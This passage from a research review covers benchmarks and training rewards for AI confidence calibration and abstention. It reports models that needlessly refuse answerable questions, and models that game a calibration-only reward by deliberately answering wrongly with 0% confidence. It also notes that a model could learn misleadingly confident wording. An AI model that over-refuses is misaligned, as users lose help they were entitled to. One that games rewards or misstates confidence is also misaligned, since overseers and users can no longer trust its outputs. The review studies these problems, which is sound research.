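The median cost is 2, the mean is 5.1 and the range is 0.07 to 105. The cost is 14.56 for a question about treating hand tremors and 1.07 for one about what two cocktails have in common.

As a check, 25 postgraduate students compared 1,500 of the questions in the same way. Their ordering had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the language models' ordering. That supports the order of the penalties but not their size, because the comparisons give only ratios. Lei and colleagues chose a median penalty of 2 partly because people often weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. That median puts the bar for the tremor question at 81%. A median of 10 would raise the question's penalty to 73 and its bar to 96%.

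#### Why the most accurate model didn't win

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and told each to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on the answerable questions, at 75.0%. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 61.7% of them right but had the best overall score, 0.823 against Sol's 0.730.

| Per 1,000 questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
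|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 375 | 309 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | 112 | 78 |
| Answerable, refused | 13 | 113 |
| Should refuse, refused | 312 | 459 |
| Should refuse, answered | 188 | 41 |

Gemini refused about 100 more answerable questions than Sol, but it also gave far fewer answers that it shouldn't have given. When asked how to treat a woman's hand tremors without being given a diagnosis, Sol chose a drug and Gemini refused to answer. But Gemini also refused to say when evidence is hearsay, which has a standard answer. It also wouldn't say what two drinks had in common, although the question described both as cocktails.

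With *C* at 2, a model needs only 48% confidence to answer the hearsay question. It needs no minimum confidence for the cocktail question, because the penalty for a needless refusal is larger than the penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the 15,000 questions have a wrong-answer penalty of 2 or less, so a model that knew one of them was answerable should answer it however unsure it was. But the models couldn't apply this rule, because Lei and colleagues didn't tell them the penalties. We also can't tell from the results whether Gemini refused because it underestimated its chance of being right or because it demanded too much certainty.

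Gemini's lead depends on how many questions call for a refusal. If every wrong answer carried the same penalty, Sol would have the higher average payoff on the answerable half alone unless that penalty was above about 8. The actual penalties vary, and Lei and colleagues found that Gemini's caution was more beneficial in fields where errors carried larger ones. With a uniform penalty of 5, close to the mean, Gemini would have the higher average payoff if more than about 10% of questions called for a refusal. With a penalty of 2, that threshold would be about 31%. A developer choosing between the two models would need to know how often its users ask questions that shouldn't be answered.

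Lei and colleagues calculate the overall score, UtilityAUC, by ranking a model's responses by confidence, keeping the top ones, replacing the rest with refusals and averaging the payoff over every possible cut-off. They rescale the result so that the worst possible system scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the main comparison, every answer had the same confidence value and every refusal a lower one, so the scores above don't depend on stated confidence. On a subset of 3,000 questions, five models' scores rose by 0.03 to 0.065 when the calculation used the confidence percentages they gave when asked. Stated confidence therefore added information beyond the decision to answer or refuse.

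#### What thinking changes

Lei and colleagues also tested four models with and without step-by-step reasoning, or "thinking". The figures for needless refusals in the table are calculated from their published rates.

| Model, thinking off → on | Answerable, right | Answerable, refused | Should refuse, refused | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (high setting) | 61% → 77% | 12% → 4% | 79% → 63% | 0.699 → 0.732 |
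| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58% → 76% | 16% → 4% | 86% → 68% | 0.727 → 0.729 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 68% → 75% | 8% → 8% | 85% → 76% | 0.768 → 0.767 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% → 74% | 18% → 5% | 82% → 58% | 0.748 → 0.691 |

Thinking made all four models more accurate and sharply cut needless refusals in three of them. But all four also answered more of the questions they should have refused, and only Luna's overall score clearly improved. Thinking would help overall scores more if the benchmark had fewer questions that models should refuse.

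Asking models to consider the consequences of an error gave mixed results. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score to 0.749, above the 0.727 the model got with the plain instruction to refuse when unsure. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 0.666 with the request, 0.768 with the plain instruction and 0.663 with neither.

The penalty for a refusal, *C*, is also a choice. The ranking of the 20 models changed little when *C* was between 0.5 and 4, but it changed a good deal when *C* was 8 or higher, and models that answer more questions, such as Sol, moved up.

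UtilityBench's biggest limitation for judging user loss is that no user takes part. It deducts *L* for a wrong answer even if a reader would have spotted the mistake, and *C* for a refusal whatever the user does next. A right answer that opens with "I'm not sure" earns the same point as a firm one, although Kim and colleagues found that people accept hedged answers less often. The benchmark therefore counts the loss from needless refusals, but not the loss when users discount good advice because it sounds doubtful.

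### BAS, a score that punishes confident errors

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) score the stated confidence itself in *BAS*, short for Behavioral Alignment Score. The score is based on many hypothetical users, each of whom accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence, $s$, is at least their own threshold, $t$. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and loses $t/(1-t)$ if it is wrong, while a rejected answer earns nothing. For a user with a threshold of 90%, accepting a wrong answer therefore loses 9.

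With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the users who accept are those with $t$ below $s$. Adding up their payoffs gives the score for one answer:

$$\text{right: } \int_0^s 1\,dt = s \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \int_0^s \frac{-t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

If the true probability of being right is $p$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope, $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero when $s$ equals $p$, so stating the true probability gets the best expected score. This makes BAS a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but BAS treats overstated and understated confidence differently. The table assumes that the model is right 80% of the time. Its last column is half the squared gap between $s$ and $p$, which is the average user loss when the losses from the two mistakes always add up to 1.

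| Stated confidence | Expected BAS | Loss in BAS | Half the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.361 | 0.117 | 0.045 |
| 65% | 0.440 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| 80% | 0.478 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.351 | 0.127 | 0.011 |
| 99% | 0.069 | 0.409 | 0.018 |

Overstating confidence by 15 points lowers a model's BAS more than three times as much as understating it by 15. This is because a right answer earns at most 1, while the penalty for a wrong one grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. In effect, BAS multiplies the loss at each threshold $t$ by $1/(1-t)$, so a user with a threshold of 90% counts five times as much as one with a threshold of 50%.

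Wu and colleagues defend this asymmetry by arguing that too much caution is often better than a confident error. That is reasonable when rejecting an answer does little harm. It serves users badly when doing without the answer means a long wait or an expensive expert, because BAS doesn't penalize those losses. However, Wu and colleagues let evaluators weight the thresholds differently, and they prove that reporting confidence honestly remains the best strategy with any positive weights.

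The 12 models tested included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, every model scored below zero, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that stated 0% confidence every time would have scored zero. On medical exam questions, where the models were right 75% to 92% of the time, every score was positive.

Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%) but very different BAS scores (−2.97 and −1.26). Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-certainty. Because the models were mostly overconfident, BAS and the ordinary logarithmic score ranked them similarly. Testing BAS on mostly underconfident models would show whether its asymmetry matters in practice.

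Recalibration raised GPT-4o-mini's score from −3.86 to 0.001. That removed the harm but added almost no benefit, because the model answered only about 9% of the questions correctly.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

A model could state its confidence accurately and still answer or refuse at the wrong times. Wang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by telling models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. This is UtilityBench's rule with no penalty for refusing, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

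Raising the penalty as far as 100 hardly changed what the models did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they still answered almost everything, and their stated confidence barely changed. The table averages results for penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ. The last column shows what each model would have scored if the researchers had withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold.

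| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fitted it | Score | Score with the bar applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

All four models would have done better by refusing every question, which scores zero. Applying the bar helped a lot, but not enough, because the models were also overconfident. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

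In one of 30 cases (ten models, each on three sets of questions), applying the bar lowered the score averaged over all penalties. This was GPT-5-nano on the school mathematics problems, where it was underconfident. With a penalty of 10, an answer that is 97% likely to be right is worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.67 points. The model typically stated about 81%, so a rule based on its stated confidence would lose most of those points by withholding answers. It scored better without the bar because it tended to answer despite its low stated confidence.

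Other work shows that models use some internal signal of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it answered 63.7% correctly. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which it had been less confident. They also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B directly. It abstained 66.5% of the time when they pushed it towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when they pushed it towards high confidence.

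By abstaining, GPT-4o gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones per 1,000 questions. This was worthwhile only if a wrong answer did at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one did good. The model also abstained on 47% of questions when told to do so only below 10% confidence, according to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

Prompt wording may explain much of the difference between these results. Wang and colleagues stated the penalty for wrong answers and left the models to work out how confident they should be before answering, while Kumaran and colleagues stated a confidence threshold and told the models to compare their confidence with it. Even then, Gemma rarely abstained until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that worked best.

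Moon measured the effect of prompt wording on abstention in 12 versions of small open models. When the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, they abstained 20% of the time. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required probability from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

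Many of those refusals were needless. When the prompt stated a required probability of 50%, the models answered 7% of the questions. Moon also applied the threshold outside the prompt, using the models' recalibrated judgements of their own answers. The models then answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right, and scored higher. So a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model is weighing the costs, and results from a benchmark that uses only one wording may reflect that wording.

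### Measuring what users lose

None of these benchmarks includes people making decisions, and most experiments with people don't assign penalties to their mistakes. The procedure below combines the two approaches, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Choose one real decision and agree the cost of each mistake with the people who bear it. Fix these costs before the test, and repeat the calculation with other plausible costs afterwards.
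2. Collect a large batch of the AI's answers to questions that users actually ask. Record the stated confidence and whether each answer was right, then work out how often answers at each stated level are right. Make the AI answer the questions it refused as well, to find out which refusals were needless.
3. Randomly divide users into three groups. One gets no AI advice, one gets the advice as the AI normally states it, and one gets the same advice with the accurate probability. Use new questions, so that the accurate probabilities don't come from the answers under test.
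4. Add up the cost of right answers that users rejected and, separately, the cost of wrong answers that they accepted. Count a needless refusal as a right answer that the user never received.

The user loss is the difference in total cost between the second and third groups. The first group shows whether the advice was worth having.

In this invented example, users can act on the AI's answer or pay an expert who is always right, and users without the AI always pay the expert. Paying the expert when the AI was right wastes 1 unit. Acting on a wrong answer costs 4 units more than paying the expert would have, so acting is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, chance of being right. One AI is right 90% of the time but states 70% confidence, and another is right 70% of the time but states 90%. Users who see 70% act on 40% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones,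 while users who see 90% act on 80% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 questions | Cost of rejecting right answers | Cost of accepting wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that is right 90% of the time** | | | |
| Users see 70% (as stated) | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Users see 90% (accurate) | 180 | 260 | 440 |
| No AI | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| **AI that is right 70% of the time** | | | |
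| Users see 90% (as stated) | 140 | 780 | 920 |
| Users see 70% (accurate) | 420 | 360 | 780 |
| No AI | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Users of the underconfident AI lose 220 of the 460 units per 1,000 questions that they would have saved with accurate confidence figures. Users of the overconfident AI lose 140 units per 1,000 questions. They are also worse off than they would be with no AI, and correcting the AI's confidence wouldn't change that, because they would still accept some answers they ought to check.

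Telling users that the first AI is right 90% of the time reduces under-reliance losses from 540 to 180 but raises over-reliance losses from 120 to 260. The totals alone would not show that increase. If one wrong answer did much more harm than the 4 units assumed here, the same correction could leave these users worse off.

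## Training models to state the right confidence

Users would have less need to correct an AI's confidence if the AI stated the right figure. Developers can train for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The formula for the reward partly determines whether the model ends up overconfident, underconfident or calibrated.

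### Rewarding only accuracy or only calibration

The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the prompt also asks for a confidence figure, that figure doesn't affect the reward. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.6 whether the model states 10%, 60% or 100% confidence.

In practice the result is usually overconfidence, although nothing in this formula favours it over underconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which tests reading across several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. With the standard reward, it got 63% right and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. That error equals the gap between 63% and 100%, so the model must have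 stated close to 100% confidence almost every time.

Rewarding calibration alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, so the best possible reward is zero. A model that answers as well as it can, and accurately says it has an 80% chance of being right, receives −0.16 on average. It could receive zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated but useless.

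Models do learn this trick. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. Trained with the standard reward, the model solved 95% of the easy problems in BigMath, one of the mathematics sets. Trained with a reward for calibration alone, it solved at most 0.03% of them, and its accuracy on the other three sets was also close to zero.

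### Rewarding both at once

Damani and colleagues add the two rewards together. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (p-c)^2$$

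The model's expected reward is highest when it states $c = p$. Any other figure, whether too high or too low, lowers that reward by $(p-c)^2$. An accurately marked answer has an expected reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer accurately marked 80% earns 0.64 on average, while a deliberate error marked 0% earns nothing.

The penalty for misstating confidence, $(p-c)^2$, is twice the average loss for users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This reward therefore suits a developer who knows nothing about how much users lose from wrong decisions.

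If the calibration part counts twice as much as the correctness part, an answer with accurately stated confidence earns $p - 2p(1-p)$ on average. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the model would do better to fail on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, the same thing happens below about 65%.

When Tan and colleagues tested the doubled version on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy questions, from 43% to 23% on the medium ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. On the second mathematics set, DeepMath-103K, accuracy fell to almost zero. But it hardly changed on BigMath and the ordinary HotpotQA questions, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

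Damani and colleagues' own version, which weights the two parts equally, greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The last two columns of the table show averages over six sets of questions unlike those used in training.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
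| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost the same. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty helped little without this reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained only for right answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

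Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from lowering the average confidence. The Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and gave every answer 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. The remaining improvement of about 0.03 came from confidence scores that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### A family of rewards from one penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, approach the problem from the design of tests. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, $t$, and then scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above $t$. (At a threshold of 75% the penalty should be 3, though the paper gives 2.)

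BAS, the benchmark score that punishes confident errors, adds up this penalty over users with different thresholds. The same sum can serve as a training reward, and it needn't count every threshold equally. If $w(t)$ is the weight that the developer gives to users with threshold $t$, the reward for stating confidence $c$ is

$$\text{right: } \int_0^c w(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

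If $w(t)$ is 1 for all $t$, the result is BAS, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. If $w(t)$ is $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns $2c-c^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$, which is the reward of Damani and colleagues. Accurate confidence earns the most under any positive weighting. Tan and colleagues prove that if the weighting is also continuous and has a finite total, the model has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

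The hybrid weights every threshold equally, but that doesn't make it neutral, because what counts as equal depends on the units. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same rule and rescales it so that a right answer always earns 1, a wrong one always earns −1 and abstaining earns $2t-1$. Rescaling doesn't change when a model should answer, but it multiplies the differences between outcomes by $2(1-t)$. Averaging over thresholds with equal weights therefore gives the Brier-type reward instead of the hybrid. Calling either reward neutral requires some view of how much harm errors do to different users.

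### Rewards that lean one way

Tan and colleagues order such rewards from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. The reward of Damani and colleagues is in the middle, and the Brier-log hybrid is at the end that tolerates underconfidence. The table compares what a model loses under each reward when it states a confidence 15 points too high or too low. A number in a reward's name sets how much more it tolerates one error than the other.

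| Reward | Cost of stating 95% when the truth is 80% | Cost of stating 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Damani and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.054 | 0.034 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.127 | 0.038 |

The rewards at the top of the table give more weight to users with low thresholds, who accept answers readily, and those at the bottom give more weight to users with high thresholds. Under every reward except the first, a model that learned perfectly would state the true probability. The difference in weighting should matter only when training is imperfect, for instance because the model is too small to estimate well how likely its answers are to be correct.

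Tan and colleagues tested the series on the Qwen 2.5 model with all four sets of questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with two of them, and Gemma 4 E2B with one. They subtracted each model's average confidence from its accuracy, so a negative result meant overconfidence. The models trained only for right answers were the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to shrink as the rewards moved towards the other end of the series. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath-103K, where many answers were in the wrong format. On BigMath, Overconfidence-1000 left the Qwen 2.5 model only slightly less overconfident than the standard reward did, while the middle reward and the hybrid left it well calibrated.

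So even the reward most tolerant of underconfidence didn't make the model underconfident on BigMath. The experiment also can't show that the lean itself caused the pattern, because the rewards differ in strength as well as direction. At 80%, the penalties in the Overconfidence-1000 row are about a tenth of those in the middle row. Models that start out overconfident might stay that way simply because the penalties are too weak to change them. Comparing rewards that lean in opposite directions but are equally strong overall would separate the two explanations.

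The hybrid also lowered accuracy on one set of questions, DeepMath-103K. The Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on that set's easy problems was 33% with the hybrid, compared with 53% with the standard reward and 51% with the middle one. On the other three sets, the hybrid lowered accuracy little or not at all.

### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

The rewards work best on questions like those in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues used the Brier-type reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the same model trained only for right answers. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, its error was 0.46, lower than the untrained model's 0.82. But it answered only 6% of them correctly, so its stated confidence must still have averaged about 50%.

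Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried measuring confidence with a critic, a second network that some kinds of reinforcement learning train to predict the reward each attempt will earn. On very hard mathematics problems, the critic's predictions had an error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the model's stated confidence. On SimpleQA, the critic's error was 0.67, which was higher than the model's.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared several methods on newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on six sets of reasoning and factual questions. Calibration error was 0.48 with the standard reward, 0.31 with a version of Wu, Liu and colleagues' method, 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 0.17 with Lee and Lee's own method. Rewards for calibration reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics by less than a point, but a Llama model lost seven points with Damani and colleagues'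 reward and three with Lee and Lee's method.

In the new method, the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. A right answer loses reward if the two figures differ, and a wrong answer loses more reward the higher the confidence in the reasoning was. These additions make underconfidence profitable. If each extra penalty is a squared difference with a weight of 1, the model earns most by stating

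$$c = \frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}$$

for its answer. At $p$ = 80% that is 69%, with 55% for the reasoning. Smaller weights would shrink the gap but not remove it. Part of the improvement on unfamiliar questions may therefore come from a lean towards underconfidence that happens to offset the models' usual overconfidence there. On a task where the model was already calibrated, the same lean would make it underconfident.

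### Accurate confidence or deliberate caution

When wrong answers do far more harm than missed ones, a developer can train the model to state accurate probabilities and leave whoever makes the decision to weigh the harms. Or the developer can build the caution into the stated confidence, so that an answer with an 85% chance of being right is reported as having a 75% chance.

The argument for training models to understate their confidence starts with their remaining errors on unfamiliar questions, which are mostly overconfident. A confident wrong answer about a drug dose could do serious harm. Many people also don't decide how confident an answer must be before they act on it. The participants in the film quiz accepted nearly everything the AI told them, and a lower stated confidence might have made some of them pause. A developer may also care about harm to third parties, which users leave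 out when they consider only harm to themselves.

Building caution into the AI's stated confidence counts the stakes twice for users who already consider them when deciding how much confidence they need. If the AI states 75% confidence in an answer that is 85% likely to be right, a user who needs 80% will wrongly reject it. The lower figure doesn't help a user who needs 95%, because they would have rejected the answer at 85% too.

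A model's uncertainty about its own ability doesn't justify stating a lower figure. Suppose it can't tell whether a question is of a kind it gets right 70% of the time or 90% of the time, and the two are equally likely. It should state the average, 80%, instead of a more cautious 70%. The expected loss from a decision changes linearly with the probability that the answer is right, so only the average matters, and 80% leads to the best decision whatever level of confidence the user requires before acting.

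Overconfidence on new kinds of question is a better reason to lower the figures. If answers marked 90% on such questions have been right 80% of the time, 80% is the accurate figure. But lowering every figure would be a mistake. The model trained by Damani and colleagues had a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones. If the larger error is all overconfidence, taking 20 points off every figure would roughly correct it on unfamiliar questions but leave the model nearly 20 points underconfident on familiar ones. Where developers have outcomes to check against, they can instead rescale the figures after training, separately for each kind of question.

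Lowering a model's stated confidence for people who trust AI too much misleads everyone who reads the number correctly, as does exaggerating it for people who trust AI too little. If the concern is third parties, a developer can refuse certain requests or require a second check without changing the probability. Where only software uses the figure, as in sorting support tickets, subtracting ten points from the confidence has the same effect as raising the cut-off by ten points, but the cut-off is easier to reverse when the consequences of errors change.

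Accurate confidence is therefore the better default, but it depends on someone properly weighing the consequences of a mistake. People often don't, and language models need training to do it.

### Teaching models to apply the costs

One approach is to put a confidence threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this by training with Kalai and colleagues' penalty and varying the threshold, but the model refused about as often whatever the threshold was. They blamed the difficulty of learning so many rules at once.

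*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a simpler cause. The training method, a common one called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjustment leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted values are again 1 and −1. The adjustment removes the size of the penalty, so the model can't learn from it.

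He and colleagues left out the division. That made the largest penalties dominate the training, so the researchers also shrank all the rewards at high thresholds. This doesn't affect when answering is worthwhile. They phased the change in because shrinking the rewards from the start kept the model from learning to tell the thresholds apart.

With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did respond to the requested accuracy. When the request rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it refused rose from 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%. That is still below 90%, and the shortfall was largest on obscure factual questions.

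They also compared this approach with the other one, in which a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward states its confidence and a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold $t$. They scored a right answer as $1-t$, a wrong one as $-t$ and a refusal as zero, and averaged the scores over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%.

| Model | Stated confidence with a separate rule | Threshold in the prompt |
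|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Neither approach is clearly better. The model that stated its confidence used only multiples of ten points, so a separate rule would give the same results with a threshold of 81% as with one of 89%. But a user who gets only a refusal can't combine the AI's probability with her own opinion, or tell whether the withheld answer just missed her threshold or was a wild guess.

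Yamin and colleagues train models to state a probability and then choose the action that follows from it and the costs. They wrote 200 case descriptions from 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education. They gave each case five pairs of costs, which put the probability at which the better action changes anywhere from 9% to 91%, and described the costs in eight ways, including as insurance, bets and plain ratios. To make the training examples, they asked each of six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models for a probability without mentioning any costs, averaged five replies, and paired that average with the action that had the lower expected cost.

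Before training, and without step-by-step reasoning, the models chose an action that contradicted their own stated probability between a quarter and half of the time. Mentioning costs also moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 points more than random variation would explain. Training reduced that shift to 2 to 12 points. When the training examples also worked through the calculation, the three strongest models acted against their probabilities less than 2% of the time on familiar descriptions of the costs.

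The models did less well when the costs came in a form unlike any in training. After training without the worked calculation, they still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of these cases. On new subjects, the models applied the costs about as well as before, but their probabilities shifted two to three times as much as on familiar subjects.

Yamin and colleagues also left out one or both costs in half the cases, to see whether models would notice that no decision was justified. Untrained models identified which costs, if any, were missing in 11% to 43% of cases, and trained models did so in 85% to nearly 100%. The best arrangement used one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision.

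This training makes a model consistent but not necessarily accurate, because the examples used each model's own earlier probability, whether or not it was right. A model that gives a 70% probability to things that happen 90% of the time would learn to keep giving 70% whatever the stakes. It would also need a reward for calibration, and nobody has yet reported combining the two kinds of training. Someone also has to specify the stakes, perhaps with severity rankings like those in UtilityBench.

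### Training the wording

A calibrated number helps most users only if the wording of the answer conveys it. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues made an early attempt to train the wording directly. As Damani and colleagues describe the method, one model acts as a speaker and another as a listener, and the speaker's reward depends on how confident the listener judges the speaker to be. According to Tan and colleagues, the method led models to abstain more when they were unsure.

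Training a model on a listener's reaction can improve the confidence its words convey, which a reward for numbers can't capture. But the model also adapts to that listener's habits. If the listener discounts everything it reads, the model could get a higher reward by sounding surer than it should, which would mislead anyone who took its words at face value.

Later work measures how confident hedged answers sound to readers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four language models write hedged answers and paid people online to rate how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded, from 0 to 100. They used the ratings to train a small program that scores new sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 on the same task, and it is fast enough to score answers during training.

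They then used it to test models' ordinary wording. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's wording had a calibration error of 0.48, which fell to 0.34 when the model was prompted to hedge if unsure. Tao and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hedged answers and report that both its calibration and discrimination improved on several sets of questions.

The ratings probably make readers look more alike than they are. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings but kept about 12,800, mainly by discarding those more than one standard deviation from the average for each level of confidence. This removes careless answers, but also answers from people who honestly read a phrase differently. A model trained on the remaining ratings might choose words that suit the average reader and mislead others.

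Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, try to allow for such disagreement. Their system represents an answer's confidence as a spread of possible readings and corrects the average against past results. It then looks up hedges with a similar average and spread, and another model rewrites the answer with them. Because the system runs after training, it works with any model. In tests with five open-weight models, it improved the calibration of the wording by up to 58%.

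The readers in that system are language models, which rated the hedges when the researchers built the list. No one has yet tested whether people would read the rewritten answers as intended or make better decisions with them. Researchers could raise a model's wording from "possibly" to "very likely" to find out directly how many correct answers people had been rejecting because of the hedge.
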